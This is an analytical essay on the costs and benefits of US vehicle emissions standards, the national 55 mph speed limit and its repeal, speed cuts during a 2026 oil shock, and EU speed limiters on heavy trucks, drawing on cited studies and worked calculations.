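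Short deadlines also made the first emissions controls expensive. According to Chen and colleagues, Bresnahan and Yao found that makers with little time to comply had to buy tools for stopgap technology and recover the cost over only a few years of production. Later equipment stayed in use longer and often served more than one purpose. Fuel injection and electronic controls, for example, reduced pollution and made cars better to drive, so only part of their cost should be attributed to the emissions rules.

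Estimates for these years are difficult mainly because cars were also getting smaller and lighter. In Berry and colleagues' sample, which covers about half of US car production, average horsepower fell by about a third between 1972 and 1982, but horsepower per pound fell by only about 8%. A buyer who chose a small car to save petrol in 1980 gave up power willingly, and researchers have to separate that loss from the loss caused by the rules. This problem affects Bresnahan and Yao's finding about the first standards less than their finding about the later ones, because the first standards came before the oil shock and most of the switch to small cars.

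### Why prices and sales barely moved

Chen and colleagues looked for an effect of emissions rules on car prices and total sales. They chose 1975 and 1979 to 1981, when stricter limits forced almost every maker to install expensive new equipment. Any visible effect on the market should have appeared then.

Estimates of the cost of emissions control equipment on 1981 cars range from about $875 to $1,350 per car in 2002 dollars, the highest of any year in the study. Costs then fell slightly while the standards stayed the same, as carmakers learned to design and build the systems better. These figures are inexact because carmakers keep their costs confidential, as Access Magazine notes, and outsiders have difficulty estimating what each part costs. Some parts also serve purposes other than emissions control, which adds to the uncertainty. For 1990 cars, Chen and colleagues cite an average of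 $862 if part of the cost of components such as fuel injection is included, and $627 if only equipment with no other use is counted.

Yet Chen and colleagues found no clear sign of these costs in car prices. The average list price of a midsize car fell by more than $2,000 between 1979 and 1980, while that of a subcompact rose by $465. EPA expected the 1981 standards to add $388 to the cost of a 1979 car, and Ford expected $596. Even Ford's estimate was small compared with ordinary price changes, so carmakers could have passed the full cost on to buyers without it showing up in the averages.

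Carmakers also had reasons to hide or delay the increase. A model by Crandall and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, suggests that carmakers absorbed all of a new regulatory cost in the first year and passed on about two-thirds of it in the next. GM, Ford and Chrysler depended on selling large numbers of cars and worried that buyers would put off a purchase or choose a cheaper model if prices rose too fast. They sometimes made standard equipment optional, used cheaper tyres and fabrics, or left out small features such as armrests. Buyers therefore bore part of the cost as lower quality, which list prices don't show.

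Longer loans also made prices easier to bear. In 1974, 4% of buyers who borrowed took a loan of 36 to 48 months, but by 1978, 60% did. A buyer who thought mainly about the monthly payment might hardly have noticed a few hundred dollars added to the price.

Chen and colleagues concluded that emissions rules had only a minor effect on total sales. Sales fell by almost a quarter between 1973 and 1975, and by about a third from their 1978 peak to 1980 and 1981, but both falls coincided with recessions and oil shocks. In May 1980 lenders refused almost half of car loan applications, compared with a normal 10% to 15%, and the average interest rate on car loans later approached 18%. The first national fuel economy standards arrived in the same years and pushed makers towards smaller cars. Because so much else was depressing sales, the study could easily have missed a loss of a few percent caused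 by emissions rules, though it can rule out a collapse.

The list prices are another weakness, because they leave out discounts, rebates and optional extras. The study's averages also give a rare model as much weight as a popular one. The flat sales figures are weak evidence that buyers didn't mind the loss of performance, because most households that needed a new car had no better-running new model to choose instead.

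### Why a later study found no loss of horsepower

The emissions standards made cars cleaner. In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (2023), Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues assembled emissions tests on new American vehicles from 1957 to 2020. Emissions per mile fell by 99.4% for carbon monoxide, 99.7% for hydrocarbons and 99.5% for nitrogen oxides. They attribute between half and all of the fall to the standards, and found that the standards did not change basic features such as horsepower and fuel economy.

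Jacobsen and colleagues compared vehicles that faced different limits at the same time, to separate the effect of the rules from general progress. California began to limit carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons with 1966 models, two years before the federal government. Emissions from cars fell in California in 1966, but not until 1968 elsewhere. Makers evidently had the technology but fitted it only where the law required it. For 1982 to 2000, the researchers compared cars and light trucks, whose limits tightened at different times.

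The result is an elasticity, the percentage change in emissions for each 1% change in the limit. For model years 1957 to 1971, the preferred estimate is 0.80, so a 10% lower limit would reduce emissions by about 8%. Most of the main estimates for later years are between 0.5 and 1.

The different years studied could explain why the finding on horsepower seems to contradict Bresnahan and Yao. The emissions comparisons in Jacobsen and colleagues cover model years 1957 to 1971 and 1982 to 2010, which leaves out every standard that Bresnahan and Yao examined. Limits before 1972 were fairly mild, and by 1982 most cars had catalysts and electronic controls that cleaned the exhaust with little harm to engine performance. A comparison of these two periods would therefore find a small effect on power even if cars had performed much worse in the years between.

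The method could also hide a loss, because comparing California with other states cancels out anything that happened to cars in both places. For example, GM lowered compression on its 1971 models, wherever it sold them, to prepare for unleaded petrol. Its engines lost real power, but this would leave no difference between a Californian car and a Texan one.

The studies also measured different things. A horsepower rating doesn't reflect drivability. A maker could keep the rating steady by fitting a larger engine, as several did around 1970, and still sell a car that ran less smoothly.

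The studies suggest that the loss was substantial in the early 1970s and small from the 1980s on. Emissions data also suggest that the later loss was small. From 1982 to 2010, new vehicles emitted only about half of what the limits allowed. Makers wanted a safety margin because the EPA could order a recall if cars exceeded the limits as they aged. They would probably have kept a smaller margin if each further cut had made their cars noticeably worse to drive.

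### Keeping an old car or buying early

The standards applied only to new cars, which gave owners a reason to keep old ones. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who described it in 1982. When a rule makes new cars more expensive, more people want used ones, so used car prices rise. Owners then become more likely to repair an old car that breaks down instead of scrapping it.

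Jacobsen and colleagues prove this in a simple model where a vehicle lasts at most two periods, first new and then used. At the end of the first period each owner learns what the next repair will cost, and repairs the vehicle only if that is less than its price as a used car, p. Let H(p) be the share of vehicles worth repairing at that price. If everyone has exactly one vehicle, the used share of all vehicles is

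U = H(p) / (1 + H(p))

If half of all vehicles are worth repairing, used ones make up 0.5/1.5, or 33%, of the total. If a new rule raises the price of used vehicles enough to make 60% worth repairing, the used share rises to 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%, and the average vehicle on the road is older.

A loss of performance should have the same effect as a higher price, because it also reduces what a buyer gets for the money. But the effect should wear off sooner than that of a permanent rise in the cost of building cars, which would encourage repairs indefinitely. In 1973 a buyer could avoid the new engines by choosing a used car from 1969. By 1980 most used cars on sale had the early emission controls too, so a driver who wanted smooth running had less reason to avoid a new car.

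It is hard to say how much the Gruenspecht effect has mattered. The average American vehicle was six years old in 1970 and twelve in 2018, and Jacobsen and colleagues think that both better durability and the Gruenspecht effect contributed. In Colorado's 2014 inspections, vehicles more than ten years old produced 70% to 80% of the fleet's air pollution. State and local governments made this worse by charging less to register older vehicles. In 2000, an 18-year-old vehicle caused about $700 more pollution damage a year than a four-year-old one, but its owner paid $40 less in registration fees.

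Delayed scrapping reduces the benefit of a standard but does not cancel it. Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that the standards introduced from 2004 produced benefits 10 to 15 times their costs. They use engineering estimates of the cost of pollution control, which leave out any loss of performance. But even if such a loss had doubled the cost, the benefits would still have been at least five times the total cost.

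Buyers who expect a rule to make next year's vehicles worse or more expensive can also buy early, which avoids the rule for as long as the vehicle lasts. American hauliers, for example, bought unusually large numbers of heavy trucks in 2006, before stricter diesel standards took effect for 2007 engines, and sales dropped sharply the next year. A weaker freight market probably deepened the drop. For a haulier that replaces trucks on a schedule, ordering a few months early costs little and avoids the risk of being first to run an unfamiliar engine.

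Car buyers can also change when they buy. Chen and colleagues cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that a $1,300 rebate in 1980 would have created 0.8 million extra car sales and brought forward about twice as many, 1.7 million, from the following year or two. The other 5.8 million buyers would have bought a car that year anyway.

If people rush to buy before a rule takes effect and stay away afterwards, comparing sales in the two years makes the rule look much less popular than it is. Sales over several years are a better measure of what buyers will accept, but recessions and changes in fuel prices are also more likely to affect them.

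### What buyers would give up for acceleration

Carmakers' choices since the early 1980s suggest that buyers value power highly. According to the wider Davis study, led by Daniel Sperling, the average new vehicle's horsepower rose by 93% between 1981 and 2003, its weight rose by 24%, and its time from 0 to 60 mph fell by 29%, while its fuel economy improved by 1%. Engines became much more efficient, but carmakers used the gains to build faster and heavier vehicles. If they had held performance and size constant from 1985 to 2001, fuel economy would have improved by more than 30%.

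This shows that once makers had met the fuel economy standard, they expected extra speed and size to sell better than lower fuel bills. It doesn't show how much buyers would have paid, in dollars, to take a second off the 0-to-60 time. That amount would also have varied with the price of petrol, which was low for much of the period.

Clean exhaust appealed to buyers much less. Jacobsen and colleagues found no evidence that buyers cared how much their car polluted the air or even knew. So very few people would have chosen on their own to accept a weaker engine for cleaner exhaust. Most of the benefit of one clean car goes to other people, so a driver could reasonably favour the standards for everyone and still prefer to own the faster, dirtier car.

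In Lin and Linn's model, a carmaker facing no rule trades acceleration for fuel economy until buyers value the last bit gained as much as the last bit lost. A fuel economy standard penalizes the maker if its cars burn too much fuel, so it gives up more acceleration than buyers would like.

European makers seem to have preserved acceleration at the expense of other qualities. Lin and Linn studied the European Union's limits on carbon dioxide from new cars, which took effect in 2012, using sales from 2005 to 2017 in the eight largest national markets. They compared makers that the limits put under heavy pressure with those already close to complying. The limits had little effect on horsepower, weight or price, but they reduced residual quality. Lin and Linn suggest that engineers working on emissions may have had less time and money for other improvements. The loss in value to buyers offset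 at least 25% of the benefit from lower fuel costs and emissions.

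## What happened when the 55 mph limit came and went

Drivers could break the 55 mph limit more easily than car buyers could avoid the weak engines of the 1970s. In 37 states, more than half of drivers on the affected roads were exceeding the limit by 1983, though they still drove more slowly than before 1974. Each year, the slower traffic probably saved 2,000 to 4,000 lives and added about a billion hours of travel.

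Congress changed the rule three times, creating three natural experiments of very different quality. In 1974 the limit took effect everywhere at once, during a fuel shortage. In 1987 Congress let states raise it to 65 mph, but only on rural Interstates, the motorways outside cities. In 1995 it returned the whole decision to the states, and almost all of them raised their limits. The 1987 change gives the clearest evidence because Interstates in cities kept the old limit.

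### 1974: a new limit in a fuel shortage

The limit was in force in every state by March 1974. The average speed on rural Interstates fell from 65 mph in 1973 to 57.6 mph in 1974. Road deaths fell from 55,511 to 46,402, the largest peacetime drop in a single year up to then. The main study of why deaths fell is the Transportation Research Board's *55* (1984), which Congress requested because several states were weakening their penalties for speeding. The study's 19-member committee included academics, police and highway officials, and managers from Ford, a trucking company and an insurer.

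No state kept its old limit, so the committee couldn't compare states with and without the 55 mph limit. It had to estimate how much of the drop of 9,100 deaths had other causes. Americans drove less in 1974, for the first time since 1946. Mileage must have fallen by only about 1.3%, because deaths per mile fell by 15.3% and total deaths by 16.4%. That accounts for roughly 700 of the 9,100. Roads, cars and ambulance services were also getting better every year. The Heritage Foundation's *The High Cost of the 55 MPH Speed Limit* (1986), a think tank's case for repeal, puts the average fall in the death rate since 1923 at 3.1% a year. One more year of that trend would explain another 1,700, which leaves about 6,700. The committee credited the limit with preventing 3,000 to 5,000 deaths.

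Critics thought even this number was too high. The Heritage Foundation argued that the shortage changed which trips people made as well as how many. It said that recreational and weekend driving, when drivers are most likely to be tired, drunk or on unfamiliar roads, fell by 25% to 30%. New 1974 cars also would not start until the driver buckled the seat belt, though few of the cars on the road that year were new.

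The timing of the fall in the death rate also raises doubts about the limit's effect. According to the Heritage Foundation, the rate dropped from more than 4.4 deaths per 100 million miles in October 1973 to just over 3 in February 1974, before the limit applied everywhere, and climbed back to nearly 4 by November. But states adopted the limit on different dates up to March, and the rate changes somewhat between autumn and winter in any year. Still, the rise as the shortage eased suggests that the shortage itself affected the death rate.

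The committee relied on several kinds of evidence that the limit also mattered. Traffic records are most accurate for toll roads, where deaths per mile fell far more than the drop in traffic could explain. Many states studied their own records and reached the same conclusion, despite large differences in their roads and emergency services. When other countries lowered their speed limits, deaths or injuries almost always fell.

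Safety also improved on roads whose limits had always been below 55 mph. The committee suggested that drivers who got used to 55 on the best roads slowed down on worse ones without noticing. But roads whose limits did not change are also the nearest thing to a control group for 1974, and we would expect safety to improve there if the shortage were responsible. The range of 3,000 to 5,000 is therefore an informed judgement, and the committee wrote that nobody could determine an exact number.

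### What a saved life cost in travel time

By 1983 the fuel shortage had passed, and the committee estimated what the limit was still doing:

| | Total in 1983 | Effect of the limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths | 44,300 | 2,000 to 4,000 fewer | −4% to −8% |
| Oil used for transport (barrels a day) | 9.2 million | 167,000 fewer | −1.8% |
| Travel time (hours a year) | 75 billion | 1 billion more | +1.3% |
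| Crash costs borne by taxpayers | $2.5 billion | $65 million less | −2.6% |

The limit also prevented an estimated 2,500 to 4,500 serious injuries a year. It was saving fewer lives than in 1974 partly because roads and cars had become safer. For example, a driver who hit a bridge support at high speed in 1974 would probably have died, but by 1980 some supports had barriers that absorbed the impact.

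The fuel saving was close to the 200,000 barrels a day that Nixon had predicted, but this was a small part of the country's consumption and only about a tenth of the shortfall during the oil embargo. The Heritage Foundation put the saving lower, at no more than 1%, or 73,000 barrels a day. It pointed out that a driver could save the same percentage by inflating the tyres slightly more.

The main cost was time. Dividing the extra hours by the lives saved gives the price of each life:

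- at 4,000 lives a year, 1 billion ÷ 4,000 = 250,000 hours
- at 2,000 lives a year, 1 billion ÷ 2,000 = 500,000 hours

Americans spent between 29 and 57 extra years on the road for each life the 55 mph limit saved. The committee's central figure was 350,000 hours, or 40 years, of extra driving to save one life and prevent one serious injury. It calculated that the limit gained about a year of life for each extra year of driving, which implies that the average person saved had about 40 years left to live.

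On those terms the limit was worthwhile, because losing an hour of life is worse than spending an extra hour in a car. But people accept small risks to save time every day, so an even exchange of travel time for years of life doesn't settle much. The average road user lost about seven hours a year, mostly a minute or two at a time, and it is hard to say what two minutes are worth. Long-distance truck drivers, travelling salesmen and people in sparsely populated states lost much more. Most large trucking firms nevertheless supported the limit, because slower trucks used less fuel and needed fewer repairs.

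Fuel savings partly made up for the lost time. At the oil prices of the early 1980s, they were worth $2 billion a year, or $2 for every extra hour on the road. By 1986 oil had fallen to about $13 a barrel, and saving the same amount of oil was worth only about 80 cents per extra hour. The limit had become less worthwhile for drivers even though its effect on safety had not changed.

### Why rural Interstates were different

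The trade-off between travel time and deaths differed widely by type of road, which the national averages don't show. Rural Interstates made up 6% of the mileage with a 55 mph limit but carried 19% of the traffic on those roads. They were among the safest roads in the country, so slowing traffic there prevented fewer deaths. The Transportation Research Board's committee projected that a limit of 60 or 65 mph on all of them would cause about 500 more deaths a year and save about 850,000 hours of travel, or nearly 100 years, for each additional death. That is about four times the figure for the other affected roads.

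Multiplying the two numbers gives about 425 million hours a year. By these projections, rural Interstates accounted for more than two-fifths of the time lost to the limit but only an eighth to a quarter of the lives it saved.

Kamerud's *Benefits and costs of the 55 mph speed limit* completed the committee's calculations by putting them in dollars and separating rural Interstates from other roads. It subtracts the value of the fuel saved from the value of the time lost, then divides by the number of lives saved. If an hour is worth $5, the 850,000 hours lost per life saved on rural Interstates are worth $4.25 million. The limit also saved about 20,000 barrels of fuel there per life, worth about $0.7 million at $33 a barrel, the oil price implied by the committee's figures. Each life saved on rural Interstates therefore cost about $3.6 million, compared with about $1 million on all the affected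 roads together.

Kamerud found that each life saved by the 55 mph limit cost much more on rural Interstates than on other roads, across a range of plausible values for an hour of travel time. The cost there was also higher than that of saving a life through other road safety measures. A government could therefore have raised the limit on rural Interstates, spent some of the gain on measures such as better crash barriers, and saved both time and lives. This was a strong argument for 65 mph, but it depended on the projection of only 500 extra deaths.

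### Most people supported the limit and broke it

In a 1982 Gallup poll, 76% of Americans supported the 55 mph limit, down from 81% two years earlier. Support ranged from 70% in the South to 81% in the Northeast. But according to *Speed Limit 55*, average speeds, which had fallen by about 5 mph in the first year, rose once the public felt that the energy crisis was over. The number of states where more than half of drivers broke the limit rose from 30 in 1982 to 37 in 1983.

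Drivers had not gone back to their old speeds, though. The average speed on rural Interstates was 59.1 mph in 1983, above the limit but almost 6 mph below the 1973 average. The Transportation Research Board's committee estimated that about 60% of the overall reduction in speed had lasted. The spread of speeds also seemed to have stayed narrow, which matters because cars travelling at similar speeds overtake each other less. Considering both the average speed and the spread, the committee guessed that the limit was about 20% less effective than ten years before.

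Lenient enforcement helps explain how someone could both support the limit and break it. Courts rarely convicted people for driving slightly too fast, and some police forces didn't require officers to issue a ticket until a driver was 10 mph over the limit. Many drivers may have supported the limit as enforced, which allowed about 60 mph. Others may have wanted everyone else to slow down. The polls don't distinguish between these groups, but they suggest that widespread speeding was a poor measure of opposition to the limit.

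Some drivers bought radar detectors to avoid getting caught speeding. The Heritage Foundation reported that one manufacturer, Cincinnati Microwave, sold 400,000 of them in 1985 at $245 to $295 each, for at least $98 million in total. These buyers valued speed enough to spend what was then a large sum. But they were a small minority of drivers, and many might have bought a detector even if the limit had been 65 mph.

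State governments had their own reasons to go easy on speeders. A state could lose federal highway money if more than half of its drivers broke the limit, but the law let it adjust its figures for errors in speedometers and in sampling. The adjustments were large. The Heritage Foundation collected these figures for the share of drivers over the limit, which for New York are from 1985:

| State | Measured | After adjustment |
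|---|---|---|
| New York | 71.1% | 45.6% |
| New Jersey | 60.8% | 46.1% |
| Connecticut | about 62% | 36.8% |

All three states were over the threshold before the adjustment and under it afterwards. The Heritage Foundation called this cooking the books. The adjustments were legal, but the Transportation Research Board's committee also found them arbitrary and wanted to abolish them. The Heritage Foundation alleged too that states put their speed sensors near the tops of steep hills, or parked patrol cars beside them, to lower the measured speeds.

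Even a willing state could not have enforced the limit strictly, because the country had one state patrol officer on duty for every 190 miles of road with a 55 mph limit. Heavier penalties didn't seem to help, since the committee found no clear link between the severity of a state's penalties and how many of its drivers were speeding. Patrols slowed traffic, but only where drivers could see them. A device that limits a vehicle's speed would have avoided the problem, but no rule required one in American cars.

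The federal threat to withhold money was hard to use too. *Speed Limit 55* had warned in 1977 that withholding it might make states resentful enough to harm both road safety and fuel conservation. In 1984 the committee proposed a milder reform, in which the government would score each state with a points system that counted a driver at 80 mph much more heavily than one at 56. The existing rule counted the two equally, which gave the police little reason to concentrate on the most dangerous drivers.

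### The politics of 65 mph

The committee recommended keeping 55 mph on almost all roads but could not agree about rural Interstates. Some members wanted to let a state raise the limit there if it took another safety measure, such as requiring seat belt use. Most found the idea attractive but unworkable, because they saw no practical way for the federal government to check that a state's roads had become safer overall.

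For years few politicians had wanted to attack the limit openly. According to the Heritage Foundation, opponents risked looking as if they favoured more deaths, and states feared losing their highway money. By 1986 the threat of losing that money was turning states against the limit. The Department of Transportation planned to withhold $5.1 million from Arizona and $1.9 million from Vermont because too many of their drivers were speeding. Maryland was disputing a similar finding, Rhode Island and New Hampshire were close to a penalty, and Nevada was preparing to challenge the law in court. Eleven western governors petitioned Congress for repeal, and President Ronald Reagan supported them.

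The original reason for the limit, saving oil, had also faded because oil was cheap again. Safety was still a reason to keep it, but the states with the longest and emptiest roads gained the least safety for each hour of added travel time. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural Interstates, which was the change these states most wanted.

### What happened on the faster roads

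States could now choose whether to raise the limit on their rural Interstates, while urban Interstates had to stay at 55 mph. Researchers could compare roads that changed with roads that didn't, in the same years and with the same petrol prices and weather. The comparison isn't perfect, because the states that chose 65 mph may have differed from the others, and a faster rural road may affect traffic on the urban road it leads into.

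In most of the states that raised the limit, average speeds rose by about 4 mph, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Managing Speed* (1998), a review of how states set and enforce speed limits. That was less than the 10 mph increase in the limit, probably because many drivers had already been speeding. Deaths and fatal crashes on these roads generally rose by a statistically significant amount.

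*Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) used the change to estimate how much states would pay to prevent a death. It estimated that speeds rose by 2.5 mph, about 4%, and the death rate by about 35%. In the 21 states with complete data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars.

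Ashenfelter and Greenstone reasoned that a state would accept this exchange only if it valued the time more than the life. The value a state placed on preventing one death could therefore be no higher than $1.54 million. The sampling error is large, perhaps about a third of the estimate. When they used a fuller model to estimate the value itself rather than its upper limit, their figures were mostly lower but very imprecise.

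Their reasoning also assumes that states knew what they were choosing. The best forecast available in 1987 came from the 1984 committee, which predicted that a higher limit would save 850,000 hours of travel for each life lost. The states saved about 125,000 hours (14 years) per life, roughly a seventh of the forecast. A legislature that relied on the forecast may have valued a life at far more than $1.54 million and misjudged the danger.

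The result also weakens Kamerud's case. If slowing traffic on rural Interstates added only 125,000 hours of travel per life saved, then the 55 mph limit took less time per life saved there than the committee had estimated for the average road. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because one is a national projection for the early 1980s and the other is an estimate from 21 states after 1987. But the second is based on what happened when the limit changed, so it probably deserves more weight.

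### Did raising the limit make other roads safer?

Charles Lave, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, who sat on both of the Transportation Research Board's committees, argued that the higher limit saved lives overall. He compared death rates for whole states, not only for the roads where the limit changed. He reported in Access Magazine that the death rate in states that raised their limits fell by 3.4% to 5.1% relative to the others.

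Lave offered three possible explanations. One was that the higher limit let highway patrols send officers back to the work they had done before being moved to the Interstates. Senior patrol officials had told Congress that federal pressure to enforce 55 mph made them take officers away from work that they thought saved more lives. In 1988 the national organization of patrol chiefs passed a resolution with the same complaint.

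He also thought that fast drivers had been using two-lane country roads, which are much more dangerous than Interstates but had few police, and that a 65 mph limit would draw them back. His last explanation was that the higher limit let law-abiding drivers catch up with those who had ignored 55 mph, so cars travelled at more similar speeds. In an earlier study, which he summed up as "Variance kills, not speed," he had found no link between average speed and the death rate but a strong link between the death rate and differences in speed.

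The evidence for the explanation based on differences in speed is weak. The Transportation Research Board's 1998 review found that the spread of speeds grew by about 1 mph in most states that raised their limits, but it should have shrunk if Lave's theory were right. The spread had also narrowed when the lower limit took effect in 1974. Differences in speed affect how often cars collide, but the force of a collision depends on how fast they are going, so a higher average speed can kill more people even if the spread stays the same.

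His point about police time is harder to dismiss. The 1984 committee had taken the same complaint seriously, and its points system was partly a response to it. The shift of traffic is also plausible and could reconcile Lave's results with Ashenfelter and Greenstone's. If reckless drivers moved from country roads to Interstates, the death rate would rise there and fall elsewhere.

The main reason to doubt Lave's result is its size. The 1984 committee expected a higher limit on rural Interstates to add about 500 deaths, or 1% of the national total. For Lave to be right, safety on other roads must have improved enough to offset those deaths, or several times as many if the estimate was low, and still reduce the total by 3% to 5%. The states that kept 55 mph may also have differed from the others in ways that his statistical controls missed. His results are a good reason to count deaths on all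 roads, not only those whose limit changed, but they aren't strong evidence that the 65 mph limit saved lives.

### Repeal and its aftermath

Congress abolished the national limit in November 1995. Opponents had testified that higher limits would cause 4,400 to 6,000 more deaths a year, an increase of 10% to 14%. Lave pointed out in Access Magazine that deaths instead fell by 0.7% in 1996, although Americans drove 1.8% more miles.

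That result is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts but weak evidence about smaller effects. Only half of the states that raised their limits in response had done so by May 1996, so the year's figures partly reflect the old limits. Lave compared the year with the previous trend, not with roads that had kept their limits. A rise of a few hundred deaths on the faster roads could easily have been masked by improvements elsewhere. For example, cars had gained airbags while the national limit was in force, and more people wore seat belts.

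By 1998, 49 state legislatures had raised limits on their Interstates, often to the levels in force before 1974. This left researchers few unchanged states for comparison, so they had to rely on differences in timing and road type. The Transportation Research Board (TRB) reported that speeds had increased in several states, especially among drivers already well over the limit. According to TRB's later summary, its committee judged that the studies as a whole supported a link between higher limits and greater risk.

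The states accepted the 55 mph limit while their highway money depended on it, and nearly all of them gave it up once that condition ended. That change is hard to reconcile with polls from the early 1980s, when three-quarters of the public supported the limit. Opinion may have shifted as cheap oil and safer cars made the limit seem less necessary. Or supporters may have cared less about the issue than the frequent long-distance drivers who opposed it.

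### Speed limits in the 2026 oil shock

Governments faced a similar choice in 2026, after the war on Iran cut off much of the world's oil trade. In March the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy supply, urged them to lower motorway limits by at least 10 km/h, as Dawn's *Work from home, avoid air travel to deal with higher energy prices* (2026) reported. The IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) estimates that this would cut a driver's motorway fuel use by 5% to 10% and a country's use of oil in private cars by 1% to 6%. The American saving in 1983, just under 2% of highway fuel, would be near the bottom of the 1% to 6% range.

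Pakistan, which the IEA cites as an example, had already made a cut twice that size on its motorways. It lowered the limit from 120 to 100 km/h for cars and from 110 to 90 km/h for heavy vehicles, and made similar cuts on national highways. Cutting fuel taxes, which encourages people to drive more, was a more common response. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Iran war analysis*, counted 185 measures by 60 governments in the first month or so of the war. At least 28 countries had cut fuel taxes, and Pakistan was the only country Gabbatiss named for a lower speed limit.

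Pakistan kept its lower speed limits only briefly and restored the old ones in June, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan ends fuel conservation, austerity measures* (2026). When the government announced more fuel-saving measures in September, those listed in Radio Pakistan's *Federal Govt announces fuel conservation, austerity measures* (2026) included halving the fuel for official vehicles but no new speed limit.

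In October Switzerland was considering lowering its motorway speed limit from 120 km/h to 80 because low water on the Rhine had worsened a fuel shortage. *Switzerland considers 80km/h motorway speed limit amid fuel shortage* (Le News, 2026) reported that the government would impose the limit only if voluntary savings failed and the country used up a substantial share of its fuel reserves. Officials had not decided whether it would apply to electric cars. Exempting them would make sense if the rule were meant only to save petrol and diesel, but an electric car at 120 km/h is as dangerous in a crash as a petrol car of the same weight.

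## What speed limiters did to trucks and hauliers

A speed limiter stops a truck's engine from pushing it past a set speed, so it prevents much of the everyday speeding that weakened the 55 mph limit. European hauliers lost little time to limiters and saved some fuel, and most of the industry had accepted them by 1997. Their effect on safety is less certain. The European Commission's evaluation estimated that they reduced fatal motorway accidents involving heavy trucks by 9%, but it relied on modelled truck speeds because the historical data were too poor. North American studies used actual crash counts, and their results also favoured limiters, but each study has weaknesses that could explain much of its result.

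### How a limiter works

On a modern truck the limiter is a setting in the engine's computer. The computer restricts the fuel supply once the truck reaches the set speed, according to *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks*, a 2018 study by the Canadian province's transport ministry (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues). Electronically controlled truck engines have included this feature since the early 1990s, so the owner only has to switch it on. Other trucks needed a separate mechanical device.

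The limiter acts on the engine, not the brakes, so a truck can still roll downhill faster than the set speed. Below that speed, the truck accelerates and climbs as well as before. Commercial Motor (1997), a British trade magazine, reported that the devices had to restrict trucks to 85 km/h, leaving a margin for error below the maximum of 90 km/h.

The EU chose a limiter because trucks need powerful engines for hills. The power it takes to lift a truck up a slope is:

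power = mass × gravity × gradient × speed

A 40-tonne truck climbing a 4% slope at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) needs about 260 kilowatts (40,000 × 9.81 × 0.04 × 16.7 watts) just to lift its own weight. On a level road, with typical air drag and tyre resistance, it needs only about 115 kilowatts to hold 90 km/h. If the driver used all 260 kilowatts on the level, and the gears allowed it, the truck would reach roughly 130 km/h. A speed limiter prevents this. A smaller engine would too, but the truck would then climb hills very slowly.

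### The cost in time and the saving in fuel

Suppose a truck has 500 km of clear motorway ahead of it:

- at 100 km/h, the trip takes 500 ÷ 100 = 5 hours
- at 90 km/h, it takes 500 ÷ 90 = 5.56 hours, or about 33 minutes more

Air drag rises with the square of speed, and the energy spent on it is the drag force times the distance. At 90 km/h the truck therefore spends 19% less energy on drag than at 100 km/h (0.9² = 0.81). Its fuel consumption falls by less, because the tyres absorb about the same energy per kilometre at either speed. If drag takes half of the energy at 100 km/h, the truck needs about 9.5% less in total, which saves about 14 litres of diesel on a trip that would have burned 150.

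The owner loses half an hour of the truck's and driver's time but saves 14 litres of fuel and some wear on tyres and brakes. Whether that is worth it depends on wages, the price of diesel and how urgent the load is. An employed driver fares worse than the owner, because the driver works the longer day and the company keeps the fuel savings. EU rules normally allow nine hours of driving a day, which is enough for 900 km at 100 km/h but only 810 km at 90 km/h.

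The example exaggerates what most European hauliers lost, because few of them could legally drive at 100 km/h. *Pushing the Limit* (Kuzeljevich, 2006), an article for the Canadian trucking press, reports that most EU countries had a limit of 80 km/h for heavy trucks. In those countries, limiters prevented only speeds that were already illegal. Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013), done for the European Commission, assumed that limiters reduced trucks' average motorway speed from 90 to 87 km/h where the legal limit was 90, and from 85 to 84 km/h where it was 80. Those reductions add about 11 and 4 minutes, respectively, to a 500 km trip.

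### The European estimate of accidents prevented

Transport & Mobility Leuven, a Belgian research firm that worked with three other institutes, first looked for an effect of speed limiters in accident records. In 15 countries, the number of fatal accidents involving heavy trucks per kilometre driven had fallen almost in a straight line since 1995. The trend didn't change between 2005 and 2007, when the EU extended limiters to smaller trucks and buses.

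This doesn't show that limiters failed. The records covered all roads, while limiters matter mostly on motorways, where only 13% of fatal accidents involving heavy trucks and buses happen. A 9% reduction in those accidents would lower the total by about 1.2%, too little to notice when the total was already falling. Countries also adopted the rule over several years, alongside other safety measures.

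Only Britain had speed records that were detailed and covered a long enough period to check the extension's effect. They showed no change, probably because almost all its heavy trucks were already driving below the limiter's speed. No country had speed records that could show what happened when limiters first became compulsory in 1994.

The researchers therefore modelled the speeds. They assumed that without limiters trucks would drive at a range of speeds spread evenly on both sides of an average. They then cut off the top of that range and calculated the new average. To turn speeds into accidents, they used a relationship from earlier research:

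accidents after = accidents before × (speed after ÷ speed before)ⁿ

The exponent n is larger for more serious accidents. The published results imply that it was about 3.4 for fatal accidents involving trucks, so a fall from 90 to 87 km/h gives (87 ÷ 90)^3.4 = 0.89, or 11% fewer. In countries with a limit of 80 km/h, the reduction was only 4%. Across the EU, the model gave these results for heavy trucks:

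| Motorway accidents involving heavy trucks | Yearly average, 2008 to 2011 | Prevented each year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 507 | 43 | 9% |
| With serious injuries | 2,159 | 89 | 4% |
| All with injuries | 9,714 | 281 | 3% |

Transport & Mobility Leuven estimated that limiters, including those on buses, saved about 50 lives a year and reduced carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot from heavy vehicles by about 1%. The 1% reduction is far below the 10% fuel saving in the example above because the assumed fall in average speed was so small.

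All these figures depend on how fast trucks would go today without limiters, which nobody knows. When the researchers assumed speeds 5 km/h higher, the estimated reduction in fatal accidents rose from 9% to 21%, and the estimated reduction in emissions rose to 4% or 5%. The higher speeds are plausible because engines have become more powerful since 1994. The formula also comes from traffic made up mostly of cars, and extra speed may be more dangerous in a truck. But limiters widened the gap between truck and car speeds. The researchers thought this could cause some accidents but couldn't estimate how many. The 9% figure is a reasonable guess with a wide margin of error, and it is more likely too low than too high.

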